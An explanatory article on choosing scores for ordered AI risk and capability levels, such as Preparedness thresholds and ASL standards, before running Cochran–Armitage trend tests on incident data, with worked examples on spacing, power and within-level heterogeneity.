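# Scoring ordered AI capability and risk levels before testing for incident trends

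## Ordered levels in AI evaluation and what a trend test does with them

AI developers, regulators and organisations that track AI incidents sort systems and harms into ordered levels, such as low, medium and high risk. An evaluator with incident counts for systems at levels 1, 2 and 3 may want to know whether incidents become more common as the level rises. Statisticians answer this kind of question with a trend test, which checks whether an outcome rises or falls across ordered groups. The best-known one, the Cochran–Armitage test, needs a number, called a score, for each level. The relative size of the gaps between successive scores is called the spacing.

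If the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3, an analyst can use those numbers as scores in the trend test to get a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if incidents were unrelated to level. This assumes that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 2 to level 3, and that systems at the same level are similar enough to share a score. How much these assumptions matter depends on what the levels measure and how the test uses the scores.

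### What the numbers on a scale mean

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens divided measurement scales into four types according to how far one can change the numbers on a scale without changing what they mean. Perrier (2025) applied the four types to AI in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, which is the source of the examples in the table.

| Scale | What the numbers carry | Changes that leave the meaning intact | AI example |
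|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Identity only | Any one-to-one relabelling | A model's architecture, such as transformer or convolutional network |
| Ordinal | Identity and order | Any strictly increasing function | A model's rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | ax + b, with a > 0 | A capability score from an item response model, which infers ability from the pattern of answers to test questions |
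| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | ax, with a > 0 | Training time, energy use or number of parameters |

Celsius is an example of an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Training time has a true zero, so one run can take twice as long as another in any unit.

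Risk and capability levels are normally ordinal, so an analyst can relabel levels 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 10, or as 0, 9 and 10, without changing their order. Stevens argued against computing means and standard deviations from ordinal data because they change with the labels, and nothing in the data favours one set of labels over another. Many later statisticians have been more permissive, but Stevens's objection is still relevant to trend tests because the Cochran–Armitage test compares average scores.

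Sometimes AI systems can't even be ranked from less to more capable because, as Perrier points out, one may beat another on some tasks and lose to it on others. The AI companies partly avoid this problem by setting levels within one field at a time, such as cybersecurity, but an analyst who merges the fields into one overall level reintroduces it.

### The level schemes in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which divide systems into three levels: below High, High, and Critical. It applies them separately to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical when it presents a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new kind of threat. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*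 (2026) announced in August 2026 that the company would revise the framework, but the company kept using both levels that autumn. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's model Astra as the first at Critical in cybersecurity. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating in November, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been at High.

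Anthropic has two kinds of ordered label, the older of which is the AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures, so a higher number means stricter safeguards. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, keeps its notes on these levels in an appendix. An analyst who used ASL numbers to measure capability could find fewer incidents at higher levels because the safeguards worked.

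The other kind grades what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1, with some uncertainty. It had revised the novel-weapons threshold that May (Anthropic, 2026, policy page), so the same label can mean different things at different dates.

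Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research, which the company meets when AI doubles the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported from a company filing that Anthropic determined on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, again with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns the company's rate of progress and the other concerns a single model. But an analyst who assigns one level to each system can use only the statement about the model.

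The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems mainly by their use. It prohibits some practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants, requires transparency for others such as chatbots, and imposes no specific duties on most of the rest. It separately presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

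The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. The indicators describe AI performance in nine areas, including language, problem solving and vision. Each area has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability.

None of these schemes defines how far apart its levels are. Some definitions contain numbers, but measuring a distance requires two boundaries in the same unit. One of OpenAI's criteria for Critical in self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI describes High in the same field as the equivalent of giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, but does not express this as a speed-up. The EU's compute figure and Anthropic's doubling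 each fix only one boundary.

The lack of numbers also makes it hard to see how close a system is to the next level. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to leave Mythos 5.2 short of CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have changed the decision. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. That is a rise of nearly 80 per cent on a ratio scale, but the level did not change.

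In November 2026, OpenAI suggested in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers build shared capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Such thresholds would have measurable distances between them, but equal steps in perplexity might still be very unequal steps in the risk of an incident. The proposal is not part of OpenAI's current framework.

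### The level as dose and the level as outcome

In the evaluator's question about levels 1, 2 and 3, the level is supposed to explain the incidents. It stands for an underlying quantity, usually the system's capability. Statisticians call such a quantity a dose, after medical studies of whether more of a drug produces more of an effect.

A level can also be the outcome. People who track incidents may rate each one as minor, serious or catastrophic and then check whether incidents get worse from year to year. Time is then the explanatory variable, and the scores are severity weights assigned to the levels of harm.

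The spacing of doses may reflect a measurable quantity, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete. Evidence could then show that the middle level lies much closer to the top than to the bottom. The spacing of severity weights depends on a judgement about how many minor harms are as bad as one serious harm, so two analysts can agree on every fact about a set of incidents and still choose different weights.

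Some published ratings are unsuitable as doses because incidents have already influenced them. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Using the new rating to explain the incidents that raised it would be circular. An evaluator needs levels assigned from other evidence, preferably before the incidents took place.

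Models at different capability levels also tend to have different safeguards and users. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at High, and it released GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical, only to a small group of vetted customers. If that model produced fewer incidents than a widely available model at a lower level, the difference might have little to do with capability. A trend test measures the association between level and incidents, and it can't isolate the effect of capability, whichever scores are used.

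### The Cochran–Armitage test

The statisticians William Cochran and Peter Armitage published the work behind the test in 1954 and 1955. It applies when every case falls into one of several ordered groups and either has or does not have some feature. For the evaluator the cases might be AI systems, the groups their levels, and the feature at least one recorded incident during a fixed period. The test statistic is

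z = Σ xᵢ(rᵢ − nᵢp) / √( p(1 − p) [ Σ nᵢxᵢ² − (Σ nᵢxᵢ)²/N ] )

where each sum runs over all the levels and

- i is the number of the level, from the lowest to the highest;
- xᵢ is the score of level i;
- nᵢ is the number of systems at level i;
- rᵢ is the number of systems at level i that had an incident;
- N is the total number of systems, the sum of all the nᵢ;
- p is the share of all systems that had an incident, the sum of all the rᵢ divided by N.

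Under the null hypothesis, the probability of an incident is the same at every level, so the evaluator would expect about nᵢp systems with incidents at level i. The excess over this expectation is rᵢ − nᵢp, which is negative where incidents are rarer than expected. To get the numerator, the evaluator multiplies each level's excess by the level's score and adds up the results. Because the excesses always sum to zero, the numerator is positive when the positive excesses lie mostly at levels with high scores and negative when they lie mostly at levels with low scores.

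The denominator is the approximate standard deviation of the numerator under the null hypothesis. The factor p(1 − p) reflects the randomness in whether a single system has an incident, and the part in square brackets measures the spread of the scores across systems. In large samples, z then follows the standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 gives a two-sided p-value under 0.05.

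The numerator also equals the number of systems with incidents multiplied by the difference between the mean score of those systems and the mean score of all systems. Stevens's objection applies to this comparison of means. If an analyst fits a straight line through the incident shares at the different scores, weighting each level by its number of systems, z is the slope of that line divided by its standard error under the null hypothesis.

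The scores therefore determine how much each level influences the result. The further a level's score is from the mean score, the more its incidents affect the numerator. Suppose three levels have equal numbers of systems and scores of 1, 2 and 3. The mean score is 2, so the middle level drops out of the numerator, which then depends only on the difference in incidents between the top and bottom levels. The middle level still affects the denominator through p. With a different middle score, incidents at that level would count for or against the trend.

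Pearson's chi-squared test, the standard test for any difference between groups, uses no scores. It treats the levels as nominal, so reordering them does not change its result. The Cochran–Armitage test tests for the one pattern that the scores describe, so it is better at detecting that pattern and worse at detecting others, such as a peak at the middle level.

The test requires the number of systems at each level as well as the number of incidents. Ten incidents at level 3 against five at level 1 might only mean that level 3 has twice as many systems. When one system can have many incidents, rᵢ can be the number of incidents and nᵢ the exposure, such as hours of use. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events at a constant rate, the formula stays the same except that p replaces p(1 − p). Both versions assume independent cases. Twenty reports about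 one faulty deployment provide much less information than twenty reports about twenty deployments, so the formula would overstate the evidence if an analyst entered the reports about the one deployment as separate events.

The same formula can compare the severity of incidents in two periods. The scores xᵢ become severity weights, nᵢ becomes the number of incidents of severity i across both periods, and rᵢ becomes the number of those in the later period. A positive z then means that the later incidents have a higher average weight than the earlier ones.

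The scores do not have to be correct for the test to be valid. If incidents are unrelated to the level, z has approximately the same distribution for any set of unequal scores, provided the analyst chose them without looking at the incident counts. Stevens's objection is therefore weaker against using the test to check for any association than against interpreting the slope. The slope is the change in the incident share per unit of score, so it is meaningful only to the extent that the spacing between scores is.

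Adding the same number to every score leaves z unchanged because the excesses sum to zero. Multiplying every score by the same positive number also leaves it unchanged because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Stevens allowed these changes for an interval scale. The scores 1, 2 and 3 therefore give the same z as 0, 1 and 2, or as 0, 0.5 and 1. With three levels, an analyst can always set the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, then choose only the middle score, t. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to t = 0.5. A scheme that fixes only the order of its levels is compatible with any t between 0 and 1, but the analyst has to pick a value to calculate z.

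## Unequal steps between levels: effects on the p-value, the power and the slope

The test depends only on the relative spacing of the scores, so with three levels the analyst chooses only the middle position, t. Sribney's *A comparison of different tests for trend* gives a formula in which z² equals N times the squared correlation between the scores and the incidents, where each system counts as 1 if it had an incident and 0 if it did not. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Moving t usually changes the correlation, and therefore the p-value.

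### The same incidents under three scorings

In an invented example, an evaluator follows 300 deployments for a year, 100 at each of three levels, and finds that 7, 7 and 15 of them had an incident. The overall share p is 29/300, or 9.67 per cent, so under the null hypothesis the expected number of deployments with an incident is 9.67 at each level. The observed counts differ from this by −8/3, −8/3 and 16/3.

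With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the numerator of z is

(−8/3 × 1) + (−8/3 × 2) + (16/3 × 3) = 8.

The spread of the scores is 100 × (1 + 4 + 9) − 600²/300 = 200, and p(1 − p) is 0.0873. The denominator is therefore √(0.0873 × 200) = 4.18, which gives z = 1.91 and a two-sided p-value of 0.056. The table shows the same calculation for two other sets of scores that keep the levels in the same order.

| Scores | Middle position t | Numerator | Denominator | z | p-value |
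|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 8.00 | 4.18 | 1.91 | 0.056 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 0.11 | 45.33 | 20.61 | 2.20 | 0.028 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 0.89 | 26.67 | 20.61 | 1.29 | 0.20 |

In this example, incidents are more common only at the top level. The scores 1, 2 and 10 fit this pattern closely because they put the middle level near the bottom. The scores 1, 9 and 10 would fit a pattern in which the middle level had nearly as many incidents as the top, so the low count there reduces z. As t rises from 0 to 1, z falls from 2.21 to 1.11, dropping below 1.96 at about t = 0.46.

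The example has too few incidents to show which spacing is right. Its Pearson chi-squared statistic, 4.89, is the sum of z², which measures the trend, and a remainder, which measures how far the incident shares depart from a straight line. The remainder is 1.22 (p = 0.27) with scores of 1, 2 and 3, and 3.21 (p = 0.07) with scores of 1, 9 and 10. The evaluator therefore could not reject even the worst-fitting spacing at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

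The problem can arise even when the dose is a measured quantity. *A Comparison of Exact Tests for Trend with Binary Endpoints* (Consiglio, Shan and Wilding, 2014) gives a hypothetical experiment in which four groups of ten subjects receive 0, 2.5, 25 and 250 units of a substance, and 0, 1, 4 and 3 of them respond. The p-value is 0.26 when the doses are used as scores and 0.033 when their logarithms are used, after adding 0.01 to each dose because zero has no logarithm. On the original scale the three lower doses lie in the bottom tenth of the range, so the test mostly compares the top group with the other three.

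In other data the choice of scores makes little difference. Sribney analyses 144 cases in three groups of 20, 36 and 88, in which 5, 14 and 24 per cent have the feature of interest. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give a p-value of 0.034. Older versions of the statistics program Stata automatically replaced such scores with average ranks, here 10.5, 38.5 and 100.5, which moves t from 0.50 to 0.31 but raises the p-value only to 0.036. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.98 across the 144 cases, so they could hardly have given very different results.

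The spacing also matters less when the association is strong. Consiglio and colleagues reanalyse a textbook example with four groups of patients, ordered from least to most severely ill, of whom 83, 88, 60 and 24 per cent left hospital within a month. Equally spaced scores give a p-value of about 0.000001. Scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1, which ignore differences among the three more severely ill groups, still give 0.012.

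### Do ordinal levels make the test invalid?

The objection to using such scores at all goes back to Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. Applied to AI levels, it has three premises:

1. AI levels are ordinal, so any relabelling that preserves their order represents them equally well.
2. A statistical conclusion about ordinal levels is legitimate only if it stays the same under every such relabelling.
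3. The conclusion of the Cochran–Armitage test changes under some of these relabellings.

If all three premises are true, the test can't give legitimate conclusions about AI levels. The example of 7, 7 and 15 incidents shows that the conclusion can change. The levels can fairly be called ordinal because the published schemes don't define distances between them, although an evaluator with outside evidence about the distances could dispute this for a particular scheme. The remaining premise, that a legitimate conclusion must survive every relabelling, is the one in doubt.

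That requirement is reasonable for a statement such as "the average level of systems with incidents is 2.3", which means nothing until someone justifies the numbers assigned to the levels. But the trend test's null hypothesis, that the probability of an incident is the same at every level, is true or false whatever those numbers are. If the test rarely rejects this hypothesis when it is true, a rejection is evidence against it, even if other scores would not have led to a rejection.

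A permutation test shows why the false-positive rate does not depend on the spacing. If level and incidents are unrelated in the example, the 29 incidents were equally likely to fall on any 29 of the 300 deployments. A computer can distribute 29 incidents at random thousands of times and calculate the numerator of z each time. The p-value is the proportion of these numerators that are at least as far from zero as the observed one. An evaluator who rejects the null hypothesis only when the p-value is 0.05 or less will reject a true null hypothesis at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds for scores of 1, 2 and 3, for 1, 9 and 10, and even for scores in the wrong order, because the computer applies the same scores to the real data and to every random distribution.

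The p-values of 0.028 and 0.20 are therefore compatible. Both come from valid tests of the same hypothesis, but the tests are good at detecting different patterns. The p-value of 0.20 is not evidence that incidents are unrelated to level.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord made a similar point in 1953 with a story about a professor who sells football shirt numbers from a machine. The freshman team complains that its numbers are too low, and the professor asks a statistician whether someone has tampered with the machine. When the statistician starts calculating with the numbers, the professor protests that they are not even ordinal. The statistician replies, "The numbers don't know that," which the early response *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers* quotes.

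In Lord's story, the statistician can properly test whether the freshmen's numbers were a random draw, because that question is about the machine that issued them and does not depend on what they measure about the players. The evaluator's null hypothesis is similar, since it is about how incidents are distributed across systems. But the story does not support claims about size, such as that one player is twice as good as another, and an evaluator who interprets the slope of a trend is making that kind of claim.

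Later critics rejected Stevens's restrictions more broadly. Gaito, a psychologist, wrote that the mathematical requirements of statistical procedures do not involve scale properties, and that he knew of no mathematical statistician who agreed with Stevens. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argued in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that the four scale types are a poor guide to choosing a method of analysis. These criticisms refute the case for banning the trend test. However, the distance between two AI levels is still unknown, so Stevens's concern applies to any result that depends on it.

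### Limits of the false-positive guarantee

The guarantee covers one set of scores that the analyst chose without looking at the incidents. An analyst who gets p = 0.056 with scores of 1, 2 and 3, and then finds a reason to prefer 1, 2 and 10, can report p = 0.028. The reason may be a good one, but the analyst would not have looked for it if the first p-value had been 0.04. With three equal groups and a large sample, an analyst who always picks the most favourable t between 0 and 1 will reject a true null hypothesis about 9.9 per cent of the time at a nominal 5 per cent level. If the groups contain 45, 50 and 5 per cent of the sample, the rate is about 11 per cent.

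Even with scores fixed in advance, the p-value for z relies on a normal approximation that can fail when groups are small or very unequal in size. Suppose 45 systems are at the bottom level, 50 at the middle and 5 at the top, and three systems have had an incident, one of them at the top. With t = 0, z is 2.29 and the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.022. The correct p-value is the probability that at least one of three systems chosen at random from the 100 is at the top level. This is 0.14, so the approximation makes an unremarkable result look significant.

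Consiglio and colleagues enumerated every possible outcome for three or four equal groups of 10 or 20 subjects each. In all four designs, the large-sample version of the Cochran–Armitage test exceeded a false-positive rate of 5 per cent for some underlying response rates. *Exact Level And Power Of Permutation, Bootstrap, And Asymptotic Tests Of Trend* found that the large-sample test missed its nominal false-positive rate over most of the range of baseline response rates. Brownstein and Cai (2019), in *Tests of trend between disease outcomes and ordinal covariates*, cite earlier work showing that very unequal groups can inflate the rate even in large samples. A large total sample helps little if the expected number of incidents at the smallest level is still close to zero.

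A permutation test avoids the approximation, and Agresti (1999), in *Modelling Ordered Categorical Data*, describes exact tests of this kind for fixed scores. But with few incidents, an exact test has few possible outcomes, so its actual false-positive rate may be well below 5 per cent, and it then misses more real trends.

### How much power the wrong spacing costs

If there is a real trend, scores that describe it badly make it harder to detect. To calculate the loss, suppose that the true probability of an incident at level i is p + δ(aᵢ − ā). The numbers aᵢ are the right scores, ā is their mean across all systems, and δ is the size of the effect. The expected excess at level i is then nᵢδ(aᵢ − ā). Multiplying each excess by the score xᵢ that the analyst actually used, and adding up the results, gives an expected numerator of δN × Cov(x, a), where Cov is the covariance across systems.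 The denominator is about √(p(1 − p) × N × Var(x)) when the effect is small. Dividing one by the other gives

expected z ≈ ρ × δ × √N × SD(a) / √(p(1 − p))

where

- ρ is the correlation between the scores used and the right scores, across all systems;
- SD(a) is the standard deviation of the right scores.

The analyst's scores affect this expression only through ρ. With the right scores ρ is 1, and with any others the expected z is multiplied by ρ. Because the expected z grows with the square root of N, the analyst needs 1/ρ² times as many systems to make up the loss. Statisticians call ρ² the relative efficiency of the scores. If it is 75 per cent, a test on 100 systems detects the trend about as well as a test on 75 systems with the right scores.

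The right scores in this formula increase linearly with the probability of an incident and need not be proportional to capability. If the probability depends on the logarithm of some measured quantity, using the quantity itself gives the wrong scores, however accurate the measurements. In the experiment with doses of 0, 2.5, 25 and 250 units, the doses and their logarithms have a correlation of 0.71, so using one where the other is right keeps about half the efficiency.

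For three groups of equal size, equally spaced scores have a relative efficiency of

ρ² = 3 / (4(s² − s + 1))

where s is the right position of the middle level. This is 100 per cent at s = 0.5, 92 per cent at s = 0.25 or 0.75, and 75 per cent at s = 0 or 1. Equal spacing therefore never keeps less than 75 per cent. In the example, where the middle and bottom levels have the same number of incidents, z² is 4.89 with t = 0 and 3.66 with t = 0.5, which is a ratio of 75 per cent. A loss of this size reduces a test's chance of detecting a real trend from 80 to about 68 per cent.

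Unequal group sizes can make the loss much larger. Suppose that 45 per cent of systems are at the bottom level, 50 per cent at the middle and 5 per cent at the top, and that the right scores are 0, 0 and 1. Equally spaced scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 have a variance of 0.085, the right scores have a variance of 0.0475, and the covariance between the two is 0.035. The relative efficiency of equal spacing is 0.035² / (0.085 × 0.0475), or 30 per cent, so the evaluator would need more than three times as many systems to compensate. A test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the trend with the right scores would have about a 34 per cent chance with equal spacing.

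| Scores used | Right scores | Efficiency, equal groups | Efficiency, groups of 45%, 50% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 75% | 30% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 75% | 87% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 25% | 4% |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 25% | 4% |

The low figure of 30 per cent comes from the large groups at the bottom and middle levels. About 70 per cent of the variance in the equally spaced scores lies between those two levels, which have the same probability of an incident. Chance differences between them therefore add noise to z but no information about the trend. The last two rows of the table show why an evaluator with no evidence about the spacing might still prefer equal steps, since guessing the wrong extreme loses nearly all the power.

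A nearly empty top level is realistic for AI, because a new level starts with very few systems. OpenAI designated its first model at Critical in cybersecurity only in September 2026. The pattern 0, 0, 1 is also plausible. OpenAI reserves Critical for a qualitatively new kind of threat, so incidents might stay flat across the lower levels and then jump at Critical. An evaluator who used equal spacing could easily miss that jump.

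Even the right scores would not solve the problem of a small sample. If five of 100 systems are at the top level and the incident rate at the other levels is 10 per cent, the rate at the top level would have to be roughly 40 percentage points higher for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Agresti similarly warns that results for ordered outcomes may depend strongly on the scores if one category is much more common than the others. The warning also applies to doses, because the correlation is the same whichever variable has the ordered categories. He also advises against relying on automatic average ranks, because they place a sparse category close to its neighbour. With groups of 45, 50 and 5 systems, the average ranks are 23, 70.5 and 98, which correspond to t = 0.63. If the right scores are 0, 0 and 1, the efficiency falls to 18 per cent, even lower than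 with equal spacing. Brownstein and Cai, citing Graubard and Korn, likewise say that rank-based tests may have low power when cases are unevenly spread across levels.

### Labovitz's random scorings

The sociologist Sanford Labovitz reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *The Assignment of Numbers to Rank Order Categories* (1970). He took 36 occupations, ranked by prestige in an American survey, and compared their ranks with the suicide rates of the men who worked in them. He scored the ranks in 20 ways. One used equal steps, another used the survey's prestige ratings, and a computer generated the other 18 by drawing random numbers between 1 and 10,000 and keeping them in rank order.

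All 190 correlations between pairs of the 20 sets of scores were above 0.90, and 157 were at least 0.97. Equally spaced scores had a correlation of at least 0.97 with every other set. The correlation between prestige and suicide was between 0.09 and 0.15 whichever scores Labovitz used. He concluded that treating ranks as equally spaced produced negligible error, and that the gain from more powerful methods outweighed it. If there was evidence that a middle category lay closer to the top category than to the bottom one, he suggested changing the scores from 10, 20 and 30 to, for example, 10, 25 and 30.

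Labovitz reported a similar result for four categories in 1967. Using a hypothetical data set, he compared two types of therapy by whether patients felt worse, the same, a little better or much better. Scores as uneven as 0, 1, 2 and 10 gave largely the same results as more even scores.

The 1970 article started a dispute. Labovitz defended his method in 1971, and Grether was still responding to it in *On the Use of Ordinal Data in Correlation Analysis* (1976). The simulation has at least two weaknesses as evidence about AI levels. First, the association with suicide was too weak to be statistically significant under any of the scorings, so there was no significant result that changing the scores could overturn.

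The other is the number of ranks. When a computer draws several dozen random numbers and sorts them, the large and small gaps tend to average out along the scale, so the spacing is close to equal. Labovitz was therefore mostly comparing scorings that all had roughly equal spacing. With three levels there are only two gaps, and t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the groups are equal in size, about 35 per cent of pairs of random scorings have a correlation below 0.90, compared with none of Labovitz's 190.

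His own results show signs of this. With 20 occupations instead of 36, the correlation with suicide ranged from 0.26 to 0.41 depending on the scores, and with 10 it ranged from 0.15 to 0.41. Labovitz advised researchers to keep all their categories rather than merge them into two or three, because more ranks make the scores more stable. He also accepted that a systematic choice of numbers might give less consistent results than a random one. Doses that increase tenfold at each step are one such choice.

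Labovitz also considered a 1959 proposal by the statisticians Robert Abelson and John Tukey to judge scores by their lowest possible squared correlation with the true ones. This correlation is lowest when the true pattern has a single jump, such as 0, 0, 0, 1. Labovitz preferred the average error because he thought such patterns highly unlikely. That is reasonable for 36 occupations, where a single jump would require all but one of the gaps between neighbouring ranks to be negligible. With three AI levels, a single jump requires only that one step be much larger than the other. The average over random spacings is also less relevant to an evaluator analysing one scheme, which has one true spacing.

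### The slope and the direction of the trend

The p-value can be valid even when the spacing is wrong, but the slope can't be interpreted literally. *The FREQ Procedure*, from the documentation for the statistics program SAS, describes the trend test as a regression of the incident shares on the scores. The table gives the fitted lines for the example, in which the observed shares were 7, 7 and 15 per cent.

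| Scores | Slope, in percentage points per unit of score | Fitted share, level 1 | Fitted share, level 2 | Fitted share, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.00 | 5.7% | 9.7% | 13.7% |
| 1, 2, 10 | 0.93 | 6.6% | 7.5% | 14.9% |
| 1, 9, 10 | 0.55 | 6.6% | 10.9% | 11.5% |

The slopes of 4.00 and 0.93 are not directly comparable, because a unit of score covers half the range with scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a ninth of it with scores of 1, 9 and 10. But the fitted shares also differ. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, an evaluator might report that each additional level adds four percentage points to the incident rate, although in the data the step from level 1 to level 2 adds nothing and the step from level 2 to level 3 adds eight points. With scores of 1, 9 and 10, the line puts nearly all of the rise between levels 1 and 2, where there was none, so it would mislead a company deciding where to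 introduce stricter safeguards.

Forecasts have the same weakness. If a developer adds a fourth level, an evaluator can extend the line from scores of 1, 2 and 3 to a score of 4 and predict an incident rate of 17.7 per cent. This assumes that the step from the third level to the fourth is the same size as the earlier steps, which nobody has measured.

The spacing of the scores can change the sign of the slope only if the incident shares rise between some levels and fall between others. If the shares never fall from one level to the next and rise at least once, every set of increasing scores gives a positive slope. The example meets this condition, so its slope is positive for any t between 0 and 1.

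If the middle level has the highest share of deployments with an incident, the sign of the slope can depend on t. Suppose each level had 100 deployments, and 10, 15 and 9 of them had an incident. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 the slope is −0.5 percentage points per level, and with scores of 1, 9 and 10 it is positive. Neither slope is close to statistically significant (z = −0.22 and 0.38), but two evaluators who used these different scores and reported only the direction would contradict each other. Publishing the three shares alongside the slope would show readers that incidents were most common at the middle level.

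## Levels that contain very different systems

A trend test gives every system at a level the same score, even if the underlying quantity, such as capability, differs among them. This variation is called within-level heterogeneity. It is separate from spacing, which concerns the distances between the levels' averages. Suppose every system at the top level can complete tasks that take a person 10 hours. If half of them could instead manage only 2-hour tasks and the other half 18-hour tasks, the average would still be 10 hours and t would not change, but no system would be close to the average.

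### Three Claude models at ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) under the ASL-3 Standard. An analyst who used the ASL number as a score would treat the three models as identical.

They differ greatly in the length of the software tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, or relies on estimates where it has no reliable times. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

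probability of success = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^k)

where

- L is the length of the task in human working time;
- h is the 50% time horizon;
- k sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

When L equals h, the probability is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unsupervised. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes it several times faster than a person would.

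| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Version of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.7 hours (101 minutes) | 1.0–2.8 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | After the March 2026 correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | After the March 2026 correction |

The figure for Opus 4 comes from METR (2026), and the other two from METR's data file as quoted in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The horizon rose about sevenfold within one level, but METR changed its method in between. In January 2026 it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the estimate for Opus 4 from 86 to 101 minutes. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected earlier models less (METR, 2026).

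These revisions are too small to explain the difference. The confidence intervals for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 do not overlap. METR also recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 using only tasks it had never published, which reduced it to about 7 hours. Adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths as well lowered it to a little over 5 hours, still three times the figure for Opus 4.

Two models at different levels can be much more alike than two at the same level. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 together, Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Opus 4 under ASL-3. On METR's older set of tasks, Sonnet 4 had a horizon of 75 minutes and Opus 4 one of 86, with almost identical confidence intervals. An analyst using ASL numbers would count a whole step between these two models and none between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.

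ASL-3 covered such a wide range partly because Anthropic applied it to Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing whether the model needed it. The next standard also had demanding thresholds, one of which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had just reached the benchmark results beyond which it could no longer easily rule out this ability, and it found that Opus 4.6 exceeded most of them. It kept both models at ASL-3 partly on the basis of staff surveys, in which none of 18 respondents thought Opus 4.5 could do the job and none of 16 thought Opus 4.6 could.

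How much the models differ depends on the capability. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4. The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed 80% of the time, grew only from about 49 to 70 minutes. In a trial of help with biology protocols, Anthropic found Opus 4.6 slightly less useful to participants than Opus 4.5. An evaluator studying accidents in long coding tasks would therefore find much more variation within ASL-3 than one studying biological misuse.

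### The open-ended top level

The highest level in a scheme usually has no upper limit. OpenAI, for example, has no level above Critical, and the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk sets only a minimum. A level can also be open-ended in practice when a higher one exists but no system has reached it, as with ASL-3 when Anthropic released these Opus models. As developers release more capable systems, the average capability at such a level rises.

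In a hypothetical scheme, systems at three levels can complete tasks of 0.5, 1.5 and 2 hours on average. The middle position is

t = (1.5 − 0.5) / (2 − 0.5) = 0.67.

A year later, newer systems have raised the top level's average to 10 hours. The other averages have not changed, but now

t = (1.5 − 0.5) / (10 − 0.5) = 0.11.

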